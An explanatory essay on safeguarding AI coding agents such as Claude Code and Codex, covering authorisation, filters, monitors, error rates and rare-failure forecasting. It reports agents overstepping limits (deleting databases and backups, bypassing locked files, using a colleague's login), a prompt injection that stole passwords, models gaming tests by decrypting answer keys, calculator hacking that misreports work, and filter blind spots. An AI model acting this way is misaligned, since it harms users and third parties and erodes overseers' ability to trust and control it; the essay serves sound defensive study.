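# Preventing harmful actions by AI agents on real computers as their use grows

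## What counts as a harmful action by an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions on a computer, seeing the results and choosing again. Each action is one use of a tool, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), editing a file, clicking or making a web request. The coding agents Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are among the best-known agents. They can work on the user's own machine, with access to files, programs and online services. They need this access to be useful, but it also lets them do damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. In 2025 an agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment, and in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup on the same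 volume.

Companies and researchers now measure how well various safeguards stop harmful actions by agents. These measurements need a rule for which actions are harmful. A list of dangerous commands is inadequate because the same command can be routine or disastrous depending on where the agent runs it.

### One task through the loop

In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks a coding agent for a like button. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex. The program sends the model a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. For the like button, it might first request a list of the project's files. The program runs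 that command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model, which then requests the contents of one file, then an edit to it, then a run of the tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the text, and the model will probably request a repair next.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before it stops, which happens when the model returns a message instead of a tool request. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that reply one turn. If the user answers, the cycle starts again with the earlier turns included in the text. A session is the agent's whole run on the user's task and can include many turns.

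The model never touches a file itself. It produces a request, and the program carries the request out, which leaves a gap before every action and another before every result reaches the model. Safeguards use both gaps:

- **Before the agent reads.** A scanner can search a web page, a file or the output of a command for planted instructions. The scanner in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds a warning to suspicious material before the model receives it.
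- **Before the agent acts.** A person can answer an approval prompt, a question that halts the agent until someone allows or refuses the action. An action filter can decide instead: an automatic check, usually by another model, on each action before it runs. A sandbox, an environment with enforced limits on files, programs and network addresses, caps what the action can reach even after everyone has approved it.
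- **During the session.** A monitor can weigh a whole run of actions together. Simple counts help as well: Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.
- **Afterwards.** People or models can review the record. By then nobody can retrieve a leaked file, though the review may still lead to a repair, a closed account or a better filter.

### Three facts about an action

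An agent's action is harmful if its actual effect is that somebody loses something, such as data, money, privacy or a working service, and the user either did not authorise that effect or had no right to authorise it. If a user explicitly tells an agent to delete her own old database, she loses data, but the action is not harmful because she authorised the deletion and the database was hers. OpenAI built the reviewer in Codex on a similar view. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approves nominally risky actions that the user explicitly requests, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* also treats risk and authorisation as separate questions.

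The text of a command is not enough to show whether running it would be harmful. The command "git reset --hard" returns a project to its last saved state, which is harmless if the user has saved everything but can erase a day's work if she has not. The filter described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) therefore receives the state of the project before it judges the command. A command can also run a program without showing what the program does. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the command that runs it looks harmless, so Anthropic instructs its filter to judge the program inside. Even a list of forbidden effects depends on facts outside the command. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation rules out sending private data to "untrusted destinations", and applying that rule requires knowing which destinations are untrusted.

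Authorisation is harder still, because users rarely spell out what is off limits. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, work with the user's "effective mandate". By this they mean the scope of action that a reasonable user would understand herself to have authorised, given the literal request, any explicit limits, any permissive phrases ("do whatever it takes") and any approvals earlier in the session. Qu and colleagues put a similar idea formally. Let A be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. For an action op, let W be the set of things it changes and S the set of items it reads from a fixed list of sensitive places, such as stored keys. Then op is overeager when

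op ∉ A and (W ≠ ∅ or S ≠ ∅).

An intention that never becomes an action does not count, and neither does an unrequested look at an ordinary file. The word "implicitly" makes the formula hard to apply, because no complete list of A exists and somebody has to reconstruct it. Agents also cannot simply keep to the literal request. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details on its own while controlling its side effects. The formula also does not account separately for ownership. Since A comes from the prompt alone, deleting someone else's files would pass the test if the user asked for it. That is acceptable in a study of harmless requests, but a general definition needs the third fact.

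Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, wrote fifty scenarios around operations such as money transfers and code deployments. Each scenario has four versions with the same operation, down to the amount and the recipient. Only the evidence about permission changes, making two versions lawful and two forbidden. A refund is lawful while the agent holds an active delegation and forbidden after someone revokes it. Three experts independently labelled the 200 versions and agreed on 186. A reviewer that judged by the operation alone would get half of the versions wrong. Qwen3Guard, a filter trained to recognise unsafe content, did almost as badly. In a test on 160 versions, it let through all 80 lawful ones and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

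Two other reviewers, however, got all 160 right. So models can judge permission well when they have the policy and the evidence in writing, but real sessions seldom provide that. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions its filter had let through, it found that the filter had usually identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent.

### Hard cases

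Programmers routinely upload code to their team's private repository (the shared store for a project's files), but the same command leaks the code if it points at a public repository. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user had authorised sharing the report, but not publicly. The filter stopped the action and asked the user what to do.

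In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on a project, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine, on the team's server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The wording of the request covered this, but the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Qu and colleagues ran a similar test in which they casually asked four agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

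An agent can exceed its authorisation even when the user names the action and says the target is hers, as in "cancel my job". In Anthropic's example, the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. Its command contained only a job name, with nothing to limit it to the user's own jobs. If that job belonged to a colleague, the agent was trying to delete work the user had not authorised it to cancel.

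Sometimes whether an action is harmful depends on a fact that lies outside the computer. A network scan, for example, probes a range of machines to find out which services respond. A security tester hired by the network's owner and an intruder might both ask an agent for a scan in the same words. Both users authorise the scan, and its immediate effect is the same. The only difference is whether the network's owner has consented. The agent has not seen the contract that records this consent, and an intruder can claim to have signed one.

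A typed command is only evidence of consent, because a user has to understand an action's effect to consent to it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and a friendly request to run it. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Any check that compares the action with the user's words would find a perfect match, because the employee entered the instruction himself, but he did not know what it would do.

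Agents also misread ordinary remarks. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a second model play the user for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why something was slow. Moonshot's Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures count any edit. A human checker disagreed with the automatic judge on three of ten sampled sessions, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documents, so users would probably mind the edits in fewer sessions than this.

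In a second scenario, a file that the agent needed to edit was locked against changes. The three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Not all of these actions can be called harmful because, as Lim and Neo acknowledge, an agent could reasonably treat the lock as a fault to repair. They then added a written project rule against editing or unlocking such files. With the rule in place, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions, where the case for calling the action harmful is much stronger. Qu and colleagues found that written limits had a similar effect. When they removed an explicit statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, the share of Claude Code runs with an overeager action rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

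### Where harmful actions come from

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model with a goal of its own. Its later article on containment adds a fifth source of harm, the user. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, similarly distinguishes errors in carrying out a task from harmful instructions. The five causes do not all involve the same kind of failure.

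An overeager action is one meant to help with the user's task that goes beyond what the user authorised. The agent may be right about what the action will do, and the thing affected may belong to the user, but the user hasn't authorised the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the pattern as neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense. Overeager actions can also affect things that belong to other people. Lim and Neo rejected an agent's login partway through a task and left a colleague's valid login in a nearby file. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to the colleague's account and submitted the user's work under her name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could close the submission, it used the colleague's account again to do so. The models used the colleague's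 login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, but in some sessions the agent never came across it, so the figure understates how often they would use a login they had found.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action will do or who owns the thing it affects. For example, it might mistake a shared database for a test copy, or a colleague's job for the user's. The action would have been fine if the agent's assumption had been true.

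In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. Actions the agent takes on these instructions are also unauthorised, because the attacker has no right to direct it. Users can also pass on such instructions themselves, as when a phished employee gives them to the agent.

Misuse is harm that the agent's own user intends. The user has fully authorised the action but has no right over the thing it affects, as with the intruder's network scan. Anthropic's category of user misuse is wider and includes careless users, among them people who order a destructive command without understanding it. Such carelessness is closer to an honest mistake, made by the person instead of the agent.

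A model that pursues a goal of its own also acts without authorisation. Unlike an overeager model, it takes actions that do not serve the user's task at all, but the two may be very hard to tell apart from the action alone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, since the model's request for permission may look harmless.

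A safeguard can block a harmful action whatever its cause, but the cause determines where any warning sign will appear. Prompt injection leaves hostile text in something the agent read. An intruder may reveal himself in his own messages. Overeager actions and honest mistakes involve no hostile text, and Anthropic calls overeager behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

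### Severity and reversibility

Harmful actions range from minor to catastrophic. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic describes using a model to grade the severity of coding sessions from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Irreversible, company-wide harm, such as a leak of a company's entire source code, scores 10. A separate scale from 0 to 10 measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, so a severe action that the user plainly requested does not count as the agent's doing.

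Lim and Neo also use two scores, each from 1 to 10. One measures how far the agent exceeded the user's mandate. The other measures the consequences of the actions outside that mandate: whether anyone can undo the effects, how important the affected systems are, and whether the effects reach beyond the workspace. Neither score improves if the unauthorised work turns out well. The scores are linked because a graver action carries a stronger duty to ask first, so an agent that takes one without asking scores worse on the mandate. Across their three scenarios, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 for overeagerness, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest possible score. These averages are a poor measure of risk, since a few bad sessions account for nearly all of it.

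Anthropic's scale combines size and reversibility, but the two can vary independently. If an agent rewrites a thousand files in a project that keeps every earlier version, the user can restore them in a minute. Nobody can undo the leak of a customer list on a public website, even though the list is a single small file. Reversibility also depends more on the surroundings than on the action. Deleting a database is an inconvenience if a good backup exists, but at PocketOS the backup was lost too. Anthropic lets its agents edit files inside the project without a filter check partly because users can review those edits through version control, the software that records each change.

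Some actions do no damage in themselves but make later damage possible. When a user at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude sought a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. That role would have caused no immediate loss, but it would have increased the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic treats risk as having two components, the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius. It observes that better safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, while wider access keeps increasing the blast radius.

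### Miss rate and false-block rate

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Some companies instead report recall, the share of harmful actions caught. Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions, so the miss rate is 9.7%.

Anthropic's first published figures for its own action filter show a tradeoff between the two rates. The filter runs a quick check on each action, then a slower check on any action the first one flags.

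| Anthropic's filter | False-block rate (10,000 real actions by staff) | Miss rate (52 real overeager actions) | Miss rate (1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents most needless interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. The columns are also based on very different amounts of data. The 17% rate represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so one more or one fewer miss would change it by about two percentage points. Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed.

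The miss rate and the false-block rate are each easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. Jing and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a reviewer in two versions that differed only in whether the software forced its answers into a fixed format. Both versions blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but the one without the fixed format also blocked 70 of the 80 lawful requests, while the other blocked nine. Of the 80 correct blocks by the version without the fixed format, 58 came from garbled answers that the system treated as refusals. False blocks can also lead to misses, because users who tire of them may switch the safeguard off or give the agent broader permissions.

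The number of actions a safeguard blocks is not enough to calculate its miss rate or its false-block rate. Trębacz and colleagues publish an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which refused seven. Calculating either rate would require knowing how many of those seven were harmful and how many of the other 9,993 were.

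## Why prevention gets harder as use grows

A person who uses an agent every day may go months without an accident, but the provider, the company that runs the model, has to deal with the accidents of all its users. The argument that prevention gets harder as use grows has four premises. First, even a very rare failure will happen given enough actions. Second, when harmful actions are rare, most of the actions a filter blocks are harmless. Third, new users bring tasks and workplaces that nobody tested. Fourth, many people use the same model, so a single flaw can do damage in many places at once. Each premise faces a serious objection, and growth also gives defenders some advantages.

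### The growth in use

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By mid-July the number had passed 8 million, according to Dong Jing's *OpenAI's Codex Passes 8 Million Users* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, though that count also includes ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI had just launched for office tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

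Most of these figures count users, and they come from companies that sell the agents. The number of actions has probably grown faster than the number of users, because people now give agents more to do at once. About half of Codex users run more than one task at the same time, up from less than a third in mid-April, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026).

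### Volume

Let p be the probability that a session includes a harmful action, and assume for now that p is the same for every session and that sessions fail independently of one another. One session goes well with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful session is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each session, the chance that it happens at least once in a million independent sessions is 63%. The chance is under 10% for a small company that runs 100,000 sessions and above 99.99% for a large one that runs ten million.

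Tests cannot easily rule out failures this rare. A model that fails in 0.3% of sessions has about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. So if a model passes all 1,000, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million sessions would include about 3,000 harmful ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million sessions without a failure.

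Providers can supplement written tests with their own past traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations with an older model, removes that model's last response and has a new model replace it. This gives a realistic sample with little effort but, like written tests, it can miss rare events. In its experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

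The total number of accidents is the wrong measure for harms that stay with the user who accepted the risk, especially if she can repair them. If use grows tenfold and p stays the same, ten times as many people have an accident, but ten times as many also benefit, and nobody's own risk has changed. Road-safety statistics often give deaths per distance travelled for the same reason. This objection to the volume premise is much weaker for harms to people who never chose to use the agent, such as customers whose records it leaks, because they get nothing from the sessions that went well. It also fails for harms so severe that a single occurrence is unacceptable.

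Better models may lower p, but to keep the total number of accidents level, p has to fall as fast as use rises. Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February, by Dong's account, and the July total was 8 million. To offset that growth, p would have had to fall to roughly an eighth of its value in five months, even if each user ran no more sessions than before. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but Anthropic observes that they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Claude models have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and a model once worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

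New models also don't always behave better than old ones. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions before releasing GPT-5.5, the new model was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories OpenAI tracked. p also depends on the work people give the model. Anthropic estimates, based on what freelancers charge for similar jobs, that the value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25% in seven months. If people respond to a safer model by giving it riskier work, some of the improvement disappears. So p may well fall over the years, but a provider cannot assume that it will fall with each release or fall fast enough.

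### Forecasting failures that tests cannot catch

Developers can try to predict rare failures they have never observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. An ordinary test gives the model each request once and records whether it misbehaves. The method instead estimates each request's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model misbehaves when it receives that request. A request that the model handled safely in the test might still produce a harmful response once in a thousand attempts, so these probabilities are useful even if every response in the test was safe.

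Much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest value tends to rise as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues measure how quickly it rises within the test set and assume that the trend continues. They turn each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. To forecast the highest score among n requests, they extend the line to the point where that share is one in n.

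In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, one request in a hundred has an elicitation probability q of at least 0.01%, and the worst request reaches 0.1%. Between these two points, requests become ten times rarer and −log q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line continues, −log q will fall by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 requests will then have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a million about 5%, roughly 50 times the highest probability in the test.

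In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to comply. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of compliance among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test set sizes they tried, including sets of only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up.

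A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate within it is still accurate enough to distinguish a failure that will happen every day from one that will happen once a year. The method's two assumptions matter more. It assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real requests, and that attackers don't adapt their requests to the model's responses. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for agents, because people keep finding new tasks for them and an attacker who fails once can change his approach and try again.

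Jones and colleagues also tested what they call misaligned actions by asking a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, so no agent carried out any of these actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for the model, such as one that made it a health assistant. The forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by an average of only five percentage points. But they acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

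In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to real user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasts can be far too low when real use includes a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with something it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these rare ones, no method that observes only the common prompts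 can predict the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst failures follow the forecast line.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on a language model that had to guard a password and on a program that crossed a simulated grid with rare traps. On the grid, the training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14. As far as they know, the grid test was the first use of the forecasting method outside language models. A simulated grid is far simpler than a real computer with files, programs and a network connection, so the result gives little reason to trust such forecasts for coding agents.

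Other researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures more directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for behaviours too rare to sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates could make the forecasts of Jones and colleagues more precise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first estimates the risk of each request, then forecasts the highest risk among requests the model has not seen. All three start from the text that goes into a model, but an agent's next action also depends on the files and services it finds while working, so a tester has to reproduce those too.

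*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind OpenAI's replay method, describes a test using about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could leak data or break something, so the researchers had a second model simulate the results of the agent's commands. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the project's code from that time, a collection of earlier commands and their results, and read-only versions of online services. The researchers then gave another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Providers can therefore test agents on realistic work without risking damage, but 120,000 sessions are far too few to reveal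 a failure that happens once in ten million.

### Rare harm and false alarms

When harmful actions are rare enough, most of the actions a filter blocks will be harmless, even if its error rates are low. Suppose a provider's agents take 200 million actions a day, of which 200 are harmful. Its filter misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic first published for its own filter. Each day, the filter blocks 166 harmful actions and misses 34. It also blocks about 800,000 harmless actions, so only about one in 4,800 blocked actions is harmful.

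The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f).

The table keeps the same filter and the same 200 million actions but changes the number of harmful ones.

| Harmful actions a day | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are right |
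|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 16,600 | 3,400 | 800,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 200 | 166 | 34 | 800,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 800,000 | 1 in 48,000 |

In the formula, the share of blocks that are wrong depends on how rare harm is, not on the total number of actions, so growth alone does not raise that share. A better model lowers p, but this also makes each block more likely to be wrong. The number of blocks does, however, grow with use, and somebody has to handle them.

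If the provider's staff reviewed every block for 30 seconds, the work would take about 6,700 hours a day, or more than 800 full-time shifts. Each reviewer would judge 960 blocks in a shift and find a justified one about once every five working days. Few people could stay alert under those conditions. If the staff instead reviewed a random 1% of the blocks, they would have a manageable 8,000 to review each day, but they would see only one or two of the 166 harmful actions.

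The provider could also let the user decide whether a blocked action should go ahead. If two million users each account for 100 actions a day, a user would see a needless block every two or three days, which seems bearable, but a justified one only about once every 33 years. Long before then, she would have learned to allow whatever the agent asked for. Tired reviewers are a problem for approval prompts in general, and they would be a problem here too.

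A person doesn't have to review every block, because the program can report the refusal to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the task. This removes most of the human work, but nobody finds out which blocks were wrong, and many of the 800,000 harmless actions may have been necessary to somebody's task. The provider could also make the filter more selective. For half of the blocks to be right in the example with 200 harmful actions, the false-block rate would have to fall from 4,000 per million to less than one per million. The tradeoff in Anthropic's figures suggests that a change that large would be hard to achieve without missing many more harmful actions.

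The invented numbers may overstate the false alarm rate. In the snapshot of Codex that Trębacz and colleagues published, the automatic reviewer refused seven actions out of 10,000. At that rate, 200 million actions a day would lead to 140,000 refusals. Even if those included all 200 harmful actions, only one refusal in 700 would stop a harmful action.

One monitoring system inside OpenAI has produced few enough alerts for people to handle. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of employees' coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, fewer than seven a day, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate security exercises. According to OpenAI, the system also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

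This is good evidence that a provider can keep alerts rare, but weaker evidence that it can catch most harm. Employees report only what they notice, so catching everything they report doesn't show how much the system misses. OpenAI's staff are also an unusual group of users. The system reviews actions after they happen, so a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas a false alarm from a filter that acts beforehand interrupts someone's work.

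### Variety

Early coding agents mostly worked on material that is easy to check and repair. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works and use version control to undo changes. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic collected 998,481 agent actions from its public API, the interface other companies use to build agents on Claude. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The sample also included agents that retrieved patient records, traded cryptocurrency and moved containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory. Anthropic could not tell which of these actions were real and which were simulated.

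The mix has been changing since then. According to OpenAI, people who mainly do office work made up about 20% of Codex users by June, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Help Net Security lists drafting messages, understanding contracts, and hiring and interviewing among these office workers' fast-growing uses. In India, weekly Codex users rose 27-fold in the first months of the year, and OpenAI told The Indian Express that more than a quarter of requests there had nothing to do with coding (*India emerges as a key Codex market with 27x user growth*, 2026).

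Rules written for programmers may be no use when agents do other kinds of work. A rule against mass deletion, for example, will not stop an agent from sending a rejection letter to the candidate the company wanted to hire. The same command sends rejections and offers. A filter that reads the letter could help, but only if it had a record of whom the company had chosen. A test set made from coding sessions would not reveal the problem, because it would include no hiring tasks.

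The most direct objection is that most agent actions are harmless and people can undo most of the rest. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures suggest that a typical action is unlikely to cause serious harm, and that a provider could concentrate its strictest checks on a small share of actions.

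But 0.8% of the invented provider's 200 million daily actions would still be 1.6 million irreversible actions. Nearly all of them would be fine, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which people send on purpose. The checks would still have to find the few harmful actions among a large number of harmless ones.

The 0.8% figure is also uncertain. Claude labeled each action by looking at it in context, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. When they checked Claude's labels on data they could inspect, it had sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper bound. Because Anthropic sampled individual actions, work that takes many steps, such as programming, counts for more than work that takes few. When Anthropic grouped the actions by task, it left out tasks that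 only a few customers perform, where unforeseen problems seem most likely to arise.

A subtler objection is that new uses may not change a model's behaviour much. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by replaying people's conversations with GPT-5.2. They separated errors caused by changes in the conversations from those caused by imperfect simulation, and found that with a perfect simulation, their largest error across 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were still useful, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

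Variety seems to be a minor problem for estimating familiar failures in chat, but a much bigger one for rare and severe failures by agents. It seems minor in chat because conversations that are two or three years old can apparently predict how a new model will behave. But Williams and colleagues tested this on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, leaving out Codex, business accounts and every conversation with an attached file. That excludes most of the situations in which an agent could do damage. They also measured known kinds of misbehaviour, most of them common enough to count, and they warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what models can do. For rare and severe failures by agents, Schwarzer and Niekum found that a missing kind of request can ruin a forecast.

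### Shared flaws

The formula for volume applies only if sessions fail independently. Sessions that use the same model do not, because they share its flaws. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that leads to a harmful action in one session out of 10,000, and that without the flaw it never causes harm. The average risk per session is again one in a million, and the expected number of harmful sessions in ten million is again ten. But there is a 99% chance of no harmful sessions and a 1% chance of about 1,000.

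The formula therefore puts the chance that something will go wrong at nearly 100%, when here it is 1%. It also does not account for the possibility of 1,000 accidents at once. A provider that plans for about ten incidents will not have enough people to investigate a thousand, and a long record without accidents will be weak evidence that the next model is safe.

GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Calculator hacking is a minor form of dishonesty and destroys nothing, but it appeared in many people's conversations. It was also the behaviour that the researchers forecast least accurately for GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7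 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live product.

A harmful action can be just as repeatable. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, the same prompt led Claude to steal an employee's cloud passwords in 24 of 25 attempts. If a thousand employees with similar computers had entered that prompt, most would probably have lost their passwords. But all 25 attempts used one prompt in one exercise, so they do not measure how often the attack would work on people with different files, permissions and habits.

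Differences between users are also the best objection to this premise. A model's flaw may appear only in certain kinds of project, and a mistaken deletion that is a disaster on one computer is a nuisance on another that has a backup. These differences should keep many failures from being shared across users. They protect less against an attacker, who can repeatedly attack many agents to find the users on whom a flaw works.

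Safeguards can have shared flaws too. A filter with a 17% miss rate might have a 17% chance of missing each harmful action, or it might reliably catch five kinds of harmful action and never catch a sixth. Both filters would get the same score on a test set with equal numbers of each kind. If the first filter missed an action, checking again might catch it, but the other filter would probably keep missing the same kind of action, for every user, until somebody noticed the pattern.

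### What growth gives defenders

A large provider finds flaws sooner. If a flaw causes harm in one session out of a million, a provider with 100,000 sessions a day will see it about once every ten days, and one with ten million will see it about ten times a day. Once the provider finds the cause, a single fix can protect everyone.

A small calculation shows how far this helps. Let d be the probability that someone notices and reports any given accident, n the number of sessions a day, and T the number of days between the first report and the repair. On average, 1/d accidents happen by the time of the first report, and npT more happen before the repair. The total is

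1/d + npT.

The first term, the number of accidents before the first report, does not depend on the number of users. A larger provider only reaches that report sooner. The second term grows in proportion to use.

If people report one accident in 20 and a repair takes three days, the provider with ten million sessions a day will have about 20 accidents in the two days before it learns of the flaw and 30 more before the repair, for a total of 50. The smaller provider will also have about 20 accidents before it learns of the flaw, but over 200 days, and probably none during the repair. Over a full year, that is one accident for every 73 million sessions at the larger provider and one for every 1.8 million at the smaller. Growth makes each user much safer from this flaw, even though it more than doubles the number of victims.

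Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, this happened because the program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making the program wait for the user's answer. A popular product probably attracts more people who look for such problems, so growing use may help get them fixed before anyone is harmed.

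Past use also helps providers test new models. Williams and colleagues could use about 1.3 million conversations because ChatGPT has so many users, and a larger sample would let them measure rarer failures. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live use, where a provider could track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer it could run the model before a failure became likely. Live data would also make the forecasts less vulnerable to changes in what people ask for.

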